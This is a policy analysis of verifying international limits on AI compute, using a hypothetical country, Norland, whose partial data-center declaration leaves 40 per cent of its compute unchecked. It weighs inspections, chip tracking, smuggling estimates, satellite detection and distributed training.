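The operator can't alter the data later, because the hashes would no longer match, and it can't tell in advance which periods the inspectors will pick. A large training run lasts for weeks, so random checks are more likely to include part of it. If a forbidden run took up 10 per cent of the days in a year, a check of 30 random days would include at least one day of the run about 96 per cent of the time.

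The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If an H100 costs $30,000, the original 60,000 chips at site 11 cost $1.8 billion, so 1 per cent would be $18 million. Nobody has yet used such a system between rival states. Harack and colleagues, who propose a similar scheme, write that many questions remain about its difficulty, cost and speed at scale. Both sides would also have to trust the isolated computer and agree on how to tell a faulty cable from an attempt to cheat.

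A simpler device might be enough for site 11. Its declared purpose is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas text answers contain very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The site could still serve a chatbot but would be poorly suited to training a large model. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code.

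The limits would reduce Norland's flexibility, because they might also prevent the site from handling images or video. New training methods that need less communication could make the limits useless. Even so, they are probably the best early option for sites that only run models, since they need only small changes to existing equipment.

Chips that report their own location or activity would take longer. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location checks on new chips were at least two years away. They thought a tamper-proof box holding an existing chip and a small monitoring processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

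### When the work moves to another site

A company can move a training run between data centers without moving a single chip. Suppose site 3 is training a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 16 terabytes in all. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that takes

(16 × 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) / (10<sup>11</sup> bits per second) = 1,280 seconds,

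or about 21 minutes. Sending 60 terabytes of training text takes another 80 minutes. If another site has enough suitable chips standing idle, the run can continue there the same afternoon.

The chip accounts at site 3 would still balance, and an inspector who arrived the next morning would find the right number of chips doing permitted work. A nuclear plant's operator has no equivalent option, because uranium has to travel by road or rail and its removal leaves a gap in the accounts.

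Inspectors could respond by examining records for the whole period since their last visit instead of what the site is doing that day. They could also measure the total volume of data leaving the site. Sending the 16 terabytes over a slower link of one gigabit per second would take about 36 hours, and would stand out at a site that normally sends short text answers. But somebody could carry the 16 terabytes out on a few disk drives, so the guards at the doors would have to look for storage as well as chips.

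### Removing a site before a training run

If Norland copies the American nuclear terms, it can take site 3 off the list whenever it likes. Suppose it does so on 1 April, trains a secret model there for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, and puts the site back on the list in July. The run uses

120,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Norland has broken no rule, and every declaration it made was correct. When the inspectors return, the 120,000 chips are still there. A state that withdraws a data center from the list to train a model can later return the chips and keep the model. It can't do the same with plutonium, because returning the plutonium would mean giving up the warhead made from it.

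A notice period would make this harder. If Norland had to give 90 days' notice while inspections continued, it would have to delay the run or use another site, and other governments would have time to ask why. A data center list could keep the American exception for "exceptional circumstances" but require the inspecting body to announce each use of it immediately.

Inspectors could also keep monitoring a site for, say, a year after its removal from the list. They would count the chips and read the electricity meter, which would need no new technology, but would not ask what the site was doing. Other states would then know that 120,000 chips had left the list but were still in place and running at full power.

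A third remedy is to make Norland replace what it removes, as Article 22 of the American agreement requires for some nuclear material. Before withdrawing site 3, Norland would have to offer one or more other sites with a total of 120,000 H100-equivalents. It could still do the secret run, but it could not reduce the total compute on the list to do so.

If the exit terms are strict, a cautious defence ministry will keep more sites off the list. Norland might offer 20 data centers instead of 30. A short notice period and a year of chip counts seem a reasonable starting point, since they reveal little about the work at a site but still make a sudden removal conspicuous.

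### The inspectors' final statement

At the end of the year, the inspecting body publishes its conclusion about Norland. If it follows the IAEA's practice, it can conclude that the declared chips at sites 3, 11 and 19 remained there, or that Norland removed them as the agreement allows. It can add that site 26 sent its reports on time, but not that they were accurate.

If site 3 had the network equipment, the body could also report that its random checks found no training run above the agreed size. If site 11 had slow external links all year, the body could report that the site was unsuited to large-scale training. Without such equipment, it should make no claim about what any of the chips computed.

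The three inspected sites began the year with 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 22 per cent of the 900,000 on the list. That is 13 per cent of all the computing power in Norland's large data centers, but the inspecting body can't calculate this because Norland never told it how many chips the other ten sites hold.

### Disclosure rules that already exist

Governments have already tried to make data center operators report to them. A European rule is in force. Two American rules came close to a compute declaration but did not last. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the second, which offered companies larger chip exports in return for security measures and reports.

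| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yearly figures on energy, water and the site itself | In force, with reports due since September 2024 |
| US reporting rule, proposed September 2024 | Companies with very large AI clusters or training runs | Quarterly notices to the Commerce Department, including plans for the next six months | Not final when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 |
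| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Companies seeking to place more chips in most foreign countries | Reports to the US government as a condition of higher limits | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |

The European threshold of 500 kilowatts is low, enough to run fewer than 400 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. The American proposal set its threshold for clusters at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which only site 3 of Norland's four selected sites would exceed. It also covered any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would include the secret run at site 3. However, the proposal isn't binding, and the order it rested on, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, has been revoked.

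Europe's experience shows the risk of relying on reports alone. By April 2026 only about 770 data centers had reported, 36 per cent of those that should have, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission considered 80 per cent of the data accurate and reliable. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* notes that some sites reported higher energy use for their computing equipment than for the whole building. No member country could give full information on how many data centers it had, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*, so the 36 per cent figure is uncertain.

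These operators had a legal duty to report, and they had to disclose less than Norland's law would require. Norland would therefore need penalties for failing to report and some inspections to check the reported figures. Without these measures, selecting a site for reporting only, as with site 26, would deserve little trust.

The European rule also shows how strongly companies resist publication. The public sees only national and EU totals, because the regulation makes the figures for each site confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed that clause almost word for word, though the Commission says confidentiality was always part of its plan. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop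 the clause in May 2026. Norland would probably face the same pressure over chip counts, and could more safely agree to keep serial numbers and site plans confidential than the totals.

Some European figures for individual sites may soon become public. On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a scheme to label each data center's energy and water use. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, summarises a July draft that set 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. That draft exempted data centers that support defence and civil protection, and left the question of auditing the reported figures to a review due by the end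 of 2028.

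## How much undeclared compute could other evidence rule out?

Outside evidence can show that a state has left a lot of compute off its list, but it can't yet rule out that the state has enough undeclared compute for a very large training run. Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a country has and find its largest data centers in satellite images. However, national estimates can be uncertain by hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and a few hundred thousand are enough for such a run.

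Norland listed 900,000 H100-equivalents and left 600,000 off its list. Other governments see only the first number. If they had a good independent estimate of Norland's total, they could subtract the declared amount and learn roughly how much was undeclared. They could also look for the undeclared data centers in satellite images or through people who work in them.

### What a partial list leaves unchecked

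*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework the IAEA uses and splits AI verification into four checks. A state that passes all four can't have broken a rule with large-scale compute, which the paper defines as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

| What inspectors check | What they might find | What Norland's list covers |
|---|---|---|
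| Whether declared work really took place | An operator reported running a chatbot but was training a model | The selected sites, if they have network equipment |
| Whether declared work followed the rules | A model lacked a required safety test | Nothing, because the list sets no rules for models |
| Whether known data centers did any undeclared work | Chips ran a large job that nobody reported | The selected sites, in part |
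| Whether there are hidden data centers or large scattered groups of chips | A data center missing from the declaration | Nothing |

A state that wants to break the rules will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden data center, their overall chance of catching a careful violator is about 5 per cent.

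The framework also requires every owner of a large cluster to declare it. Under a voluntary list, an unlisted data center isn't a violation, so outside evidence is mostly useful for estimating how much compute the list omits.

### Production and sales records

The best place to count AI chips is near the factory, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

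Memory supply limits how many AI chips can be built. If each chip needs six stacks of memory and the makers sold 12 million stacks, nobody could have built more than 2 million chips. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes much of the public data on AI chips, describes a database that tracks memory, processors and packaging for this kind of analysis in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It also applies the method to China, and estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

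Sales records give a second count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. It leaves out smaller designers, and the chips it counts as delivered may not be running yet. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's worldwide total, which came from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

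These records show who bought chips much more reliably than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch had found the data centers for only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

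Estimates also go out of date quickly. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. An analyst who missed only Broadcom's deliveries for that quarter could be wrong by 2 million H100-equivalents.

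The H100-equivalent is a rough unit, so two states with the same declared total could have quite different capabilities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in converting each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. This leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter a great deal. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak compute grew only 2.6-fold.

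### Customs records and smuggled chips

Customs records help show which countries chips are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Analysts can also compare the trade records of two partners. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The largest American smuggling indictment concerns about $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch converts to roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

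Customs data can therefore reveal a flow of that size, but they are much weaker on small shipments and don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home. The gap for domestic chips is growing in China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

One company's accounts come close to a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes. Nvidia found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves

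136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for,

or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. As with uranium, the gap doesn't show where the missing chips went. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a US Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and the Justice Department is also investigating.

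Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. Court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate channels gave a middle estimate of about 530,000, and reports about sellers inside China gave about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on journalism and share some cases.

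The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The true amount is a quarter more than the known cases if reporters and prosecutors have found 80 per cent of it, and ten times as much if they have found 10 per cent. C4ADS (2026), which studied chip diversion using trade data and six months of government records, also considers its count almost certainly too low.

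These figures give a rough total for China. Known cases of diverted or missing chips add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch describes as about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. China's legal and domestic stock was therefore about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, and the total was

1.2 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.9 million.

The low and high estimates for smuggling put China's total stock at 1.5 million and 2.8 million, so uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range from 20 per cent below the middle figure to 50 per cent above it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the data have limited coverage and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

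Even a government that wanted to make an honest declaration would have trouble counting smuggled chips. Their owners may not report them for a list that foreigners will read, since doing so could expose their suppliers to prosecution. Counting chips by country also misses capacity rented abroad. Current American rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in foreign data centers, and these chips would belong on the host country's list.

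### Subtracting the declared compute

Suppose analysts estimate that a state has 10 million H100-equivalents, give or take 20 per cent, and the state declares 8 million. Its undeclared stock is then

(10 million ± 2 million) − 8 million = 0 to 4 million.

Two million is the middle of that range. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, 2 million chips could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in

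10<sup>27</sup> / (2,000,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about 14 days. That is ten times the threshold in SB 53, California's law on large AI models, and about 15 times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, by the figures in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The same evidence fits a state that has declared everything and a state that is hiding 4 million H100-equivalents.

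The next table shows how the range changes if the state declares more or the analysts' estimate improves. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents, and the middle estimate of the national stock is always 10 million.

| Declared | Undeclared, if the estimate is within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 9 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 9.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
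| 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

If the state declares 8 million H100-equivalents, cutting the estimate's error from 20 to 5 per cent counts against it, because the better estimate proves that at least 1.5 million are undeclared. Declaring more lowers the whole range of possible undeclared compute, but with a 20 per cent error, even a state that declared all 10 million couldn't show that it wasn't hiding another 2 million.

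A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP over 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. To rule out such a run, even in a state that had declared everything, analysts would have to know the national stock to within about 3 per cent. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would need to know it to within 0.3 per cent. The public estimates for China are much less accurate than either case requires.

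The declared number can be wrong too. A state that claimed more chips than it had would make the remainder look smaller, so inspectors need to confirm that the chips on the list exist. If the declared 8 million could be wrong by 5 per cent, the largest possible remainder would rise from 4 million to 4.4 million. Inspectors could reduce this error by counting chips at more sites, and it matters less than the error in the national estimate.

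If China declared the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, the undeclared remainder would be the smuggled stock of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A developer that controlled all of it could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 18 to 100 days. That stock is an upper limit on what a single project could use, and many of the chips are probably spread among different owners, since one Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

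### Satellites and electricity

Analysts can also look for the data centers themselves in satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Its compute is about 7 per cent of that at the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

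Epoch followed the construction building by building. It inferred that a building was in use from signs such as moving cooling fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. It also noticed that one of the site's three zones lacked the cooling that AI work usually needs. As a new building began operating, Epoch's estimate for the site rose from 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 81,000 in August.

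The chips are not visible from space, so Epoch estimates power from the cooling equipment. It then works out the number of chips from company statements and assumptions about which chips Huawei installed. It also assumes that 76 per cent of the racks are in use, the figure reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents, a third more than Epoch's estimate.

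Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller data centers are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. How much compute fits under this limit depends on the chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 megawatts there would support fewer than 5,000. The worldwide figures from January 2026 imply about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would allow about 15,000. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit in sites too small for satellites to detect reliably.

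Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Infrared images can help show that a site is in use, because a busy data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Satellites may miss sites that a state has hidden, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity use is much more informative about a single site than about a whole country. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 2 million H100s would draw 2.6 gigawatts. In a country that uses 500 gigawatts on average, this is about half a per cent of demand, and a change in the weather can shift demand by more than that. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) warns that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations. Metering a site from outside the fence also can't show whether it is a data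 center or a factory that uses as much power.

### Suppliers, money and staff

Building a large data center leaves records of orders for chips, cooling equipment and other specialised parts. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and confidential records could help reveal hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues add that banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering.

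Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 2 million H100-equivalents would cost about $158 billion. Spending that much would be hard to miss in a public company's accounts, but governments can keep parts of their military budgets secret. Supplier records also become less useful as a project gets smaller, because its orders look more like other buyers' orders.

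A large AI project also needs a lot of people, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup> ≈ 94 per cent.

For a team of 30, it would be only 26 per cent. People on a secret project are also unlikely to act independently, since a government would choose them for loyalty and watch them. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work, which would leave fewer people who could come forward.

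Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The firm paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

A whistleblower has little to report under a partial list, because leaving a site out breaks no promise. Norland could change this by declaring its national total of chips without revealing where the unlisted sites are. An employee who knew of 100,000 chips beyond that total could then report that the declaration was false, and outside analysts would have a specific number to test.

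### Training across many small sites

Satellites and electricity meters are most useful if large training runs need large sites. Training normally requires very fast links between chips, but a family of methods called DiLoCo needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that methods for training a model across many sites can cope when some sites drop out, and that they become more effective as models get larger. Startups had by then trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper says it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the most advanced models, but warns that large training runs could become harder to detect by their sites within a decade.

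Results from 2026 went further. Rahman describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, whose distributed training run kept its chips computing 94.5 per cent of the time instead of waiting for data. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can keep training when some hardware fails and mix different types of chip in one run.

Distributed training can also use large sites. A 2025 study by Epoch AI, which Rahman cites, found that a developer could link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to train one model. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total, an average of about 435 megawatts each. Satellites could easily find sites of that size, but analysts might not realise that they were linked.

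Small sites are the harder problem. Rahman ran a simulation that extrapolates published results and concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed several training thresholds using sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. But the hardware required rises steeply for the largest runs, so a concentrated cluster still has a big advantage.

Spreading the work out creates more sites to find. If each of 50 small sites had a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 39 per cent. But each site found would reveal only a fiftieth of the compute and might look like an ordinary server room. Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger training run.

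The remainder calculation works however widely a state spreads its chips, because it is based on the total number of chips. If distributed training halved the efficiency of the 2 million undeclared chips, the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run would take 29 days instead of 14. A better estimate of the national chip stock would therefore help observers more than additional satellite images.

### Following chips from the factory

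Inspectors could get a better estimate by following chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture until the owner destroys them. They think this could work even if a developer spread training over fairly small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that searches for hidden sites become impractical as the relevant sites get smaller, whereas tracking new chips does not depend on site size.

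Tracking would need the cooperation of every country that makes advanced chips, including China. It would also miss chips that left the factory before tracking began, unless inspectors could trace them afterwards.

Growth would make those older chips less important over time. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, today's chips will make up 40 per cent of it in one year, 16 per cent in two and about 6 per cent in three. But they will still work, so a state with 2 million hidden H100-equivalents today could still perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two weeks in 2029, though a run of that size may be much less remarkable by then.

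## Would a partial declaration build confidence or false assurance?

A partial declaration could build confidence or false assurance, depending on what governments use it for. Inspecting a few listed data centers can show that rival companies face the same rules, give inspectors practice, or check a promise about those particular sites. It can't show that a country is keeping to a national limit on AI development, because the country could break the limit at a site it never listed. False assurance is most likely if governments set up a list for one of those first three, easier purposes and later treat its clean inspection reports as evidence that the country is keeping to the limit.

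### Equal treatment and practice

Nuclear-weapon states made their offers in response to a complaint about unequal burdens, and a similar complaint is likely in AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect checks on exported chips to be among the first uses of verification hardware. A country that buys American chips might have to prove where they are and who uses them. Its cloud companies would then carry a burden that their American competitors did not, unless the United States opened some of its own data centers to the same checks.

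A partial list is enough to reassure competitors, since they mainly want to know that their rivals face inspections too. But inspectors would have to use the same procedures in both countries and rotate their visits among rival companies, as the IAEA did with American fuel plants in the 1980s.

Training inspectors requires an even smaller declaration. One cooperative data center might be enough, and the host could choose it. It should resemble the sites that would matter in a later agreement, because inspectors who practise on a small university cluster won't learn how to check 120,000 chips that are training a model.

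Inspectors could also use a practice site to run a test that would be awkward anywhere else, by having a team hide training runs in the data center and then trying to find them. Aarne and Petrie recommend a similar test for verification chips, in which security teams, including intelligence agencies, try to sabotage production and earn rewards if they succeed. If inspectors found 16 of 20 hidden runs, their estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 56 to 94 per cent. Governments could then judge how far to trust a clean inspection of a similar site.

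### Checking a promise about named sites

Suppose Norland promises that nobody will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at site 3 without first running agreed safety tests. Inspectors could check this with a partial list that includes site 3, because the promise covers only that site. They would also need equipment that shows what the chips are computing, and Norland would have to give up the right to remove the site from the list without notice.

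Aarne and Petrie's proposal would build that equipment into the chips. A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, adds a second processor to an AI chip and seals both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor monitors the chip's work and produces statements that outsiders can verify. For a training run, these might give the amount of compute, the size of the model, and which safety tests the developer ran and when. The developer could instead prove that the run met the agreed rules without revealing the figures.

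If nearly all the significant work at site 3 produced such records, observers could conclude that no large forbidden run had taken place there. They could then check whether every model Norland's companies had released matched a reported run. If so, none of the released models came from a hidden run. Aarne and Petrie think a large hidden run would then be unlikely, because few companies would pay for an expensive model they could never sell. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot company but not for an intelligence agency, which might want a model precisely because nobody else knew of it.

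If flexHEG chips were scarce, Norland could use a few just to test the finished model. Aarne and Petrie think this would provide much of the reassurance with far less hardware.

A stricter version would enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, the chips could block transfers of a model's parameters to any device outside an approved group. With today's hardware, a company could move a half-finished run from site 3 to an unlisted site in an afternoon, but under this rule it would have to start the run over there.

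Both sides would have to trust the hardware, so Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed examination. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent.

With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against a state that wants to train a large model, which takes many altered chips, than against one that wants to steal a model, which might take a single altered device. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras in the factories, independent testing, and random assignment of devices to buyers.

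Even if the chips at site 3 worked perfectly, the rest of the country would remain unchecked. Aarne and Petrie concede that targeted verification "cannot speak to activities in non-flexHEG data centers" and that governments might continue an AI race in secret.

### Why a national limit needs a nearly complete count

Interest in national or global limits has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow the most advanced AI development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). To enforce a slowdown, governments would need to know about nearly all the chips that developers could use to violate it.

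*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out three kinds of measure that a pause would require: limits built into the chips, a system for tracing chips and their users, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. It compares these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if any one is missing. Tracing would include a global registry of compute and a record of everyone who had held each chip. A voluntary list of 30 data centers would supply only a small part of that information.

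Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion about a cap on a country's total data center compute. They write that such a cap would not require special chips but would require effective tracking of the supply chain. Unlisted chips also count towards the total, so inspectors can't verify compliance by visiting listed sites alone.

The lower the limit on a training run, the more complete the count of chips must be. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often mention 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as an initial ceiling. A run of that size needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 0.03 per cent of a national stock of 10 million. No government could trace its chips that precisely today. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need about 3 per cent of the stock, but public estimates of China's stock are not precise to within 3 per cent either.

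Ordinary losses make diversion harder to detect. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let some of its chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data center. If 1 per cent of a 10-million-chip stock normally disappeared from the records through bad bookkeeping, theft and unreported scrapping, a state could divert 100,000 chips without standing out. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Better record-keeping by honest owners would make such a diversion easier to detect, because there would be fewer innocent losses to hide it.

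Aarne and Petrie are still fairly optimistic about a census of existing chips. A small number of multinational companies own most of them, and export rules already require those companies to keep records. They doubt anyone could prove that a government had no secret data centers, but they think a census could reduce the unaccounted-for compute to a level comparable to marginal sources such as gaming chips. They also think the developers with the most compute will stay ahead of everyone else, so rules would mainly need to cover the most advanced models at any given time.

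Whether that is good enough depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If the concern is one country pulling far ahead of the others, a small hidden stock of compute matters little. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, that stock becomes more dangerous each year, because better training methods reach that level with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to revise the ceiling quickly, and a lower ceiling would require an even more complete count. Norland's list is inadequate on either view, because it leaves out 40 per cent of the compute in the country's large data centers.

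### The case for starting with some sites

The main political advantage of a partial list is that governments could agree on it sooner. Norland can offer 30 data centers without first settling what to do about its army and intelligence services. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rated how feasible several nuclear methods would be for AI. It gave voluntary reporting by AI developers a medium rating, partly because developers already publish documents about each model's abilities and risks. Compulsory hardware inventories for data centers were rated low because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

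Norland's approach avoids part of that obstacle because its own law compels companies to report, so the inspecting body needs no authority over them. Somebody would still have to set up and fund the body, but a few interested governments could do that without a global treaty. However, offering a list is politically easy largely because the state can leave sites out, and because it can, the list is uninformative about the country as a whole.

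Secrecy is a good reason to exclude some sites now, when an inspector's best tools are access to the building and its records, but it may become a weaker one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a military data center with no outside network connection could use flexHEGs and release only short statements that it had followed the rules. If such equipment worked well at commercial sites for a few years, a government would find it harder to explain why it couldn't install the same equipment at some of its excluded sites.

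The best argument for starting early is that governments would get practice before a crisis. After a serious AI accident, they might want to verify a limit within weeks. If they had never inspected a data center, they would have to recruit inspectors, negotiate access and find out which methods worked, all while suspecting one another of racing ahead. The first facility attachments under the American nuclear agreement took about a year, in much calmer conditions. Harack and colleagues find that work done now can reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns about them. A country with three inspected data centers could extend the same contracts, cameras and procedures to 30 much faster than it could set up a system from nothing.

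This argument works even if the inspections prove nothing about the country as a whole, but it requires somebody to prepare to extend them to the other 27 listed sites, for example by agreeing on standard terms for those sites and training more inspectors than the first three need.

Supporters also hope that informal checks will grow into a treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's account, developers and governments that can see their rivals following a safety rule feel less pressure to break it to get ahead, and after some years they might be willing to make the rule formal. This is plausible, but it works only if they worry mainly about the work they can see. If Norland's rivals care most about its ten unlisted sites, good reports from the other 30 won't relieve much of the pressure.

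### How a partial list could mislead

Governments and journalists may take a clean report on a few sites to mean that the whole country is complying, as observers did with Iraq before 1991. This mistake is more likely when the state has chosen the sites itself, because it will probably publicise the result.

The inspecting body can reduce this risk by stating in the same sentence what it found and how much it inspected. For Norland, it might report that inspectors found no breach at three sites, which hold 13 per cent of the computing power in the country's large data centers, and that they did not inspect the ten unlisted sites. Norland's government could still quote only the first half, but other governments and the press could read the rest. To write that sentence, though, the body needs to know the total computing power in Norland's large data centers.

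The second danger is that a state will move its sensitive work off the list. A developer that could link all 600,000 H100-equivalents at Norland's unlisted sites could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 48 days. Aarne and Petrie point out that an actor willing to break the rules at a monitored site would also be willing to move to an unmonitored one, and in Norland the move would be easy.

A defender of the list can reply that moving work takes time and money, but this is convincing only if little compute is left off. If only 60,000 H100-equivalents were outside the list, the same run would take about 16 months, and Norland would have to stop whatever those chips were already doing. So the objection is very strong against Norland's present list but much weaker against one covering 96 per cent of its compute.

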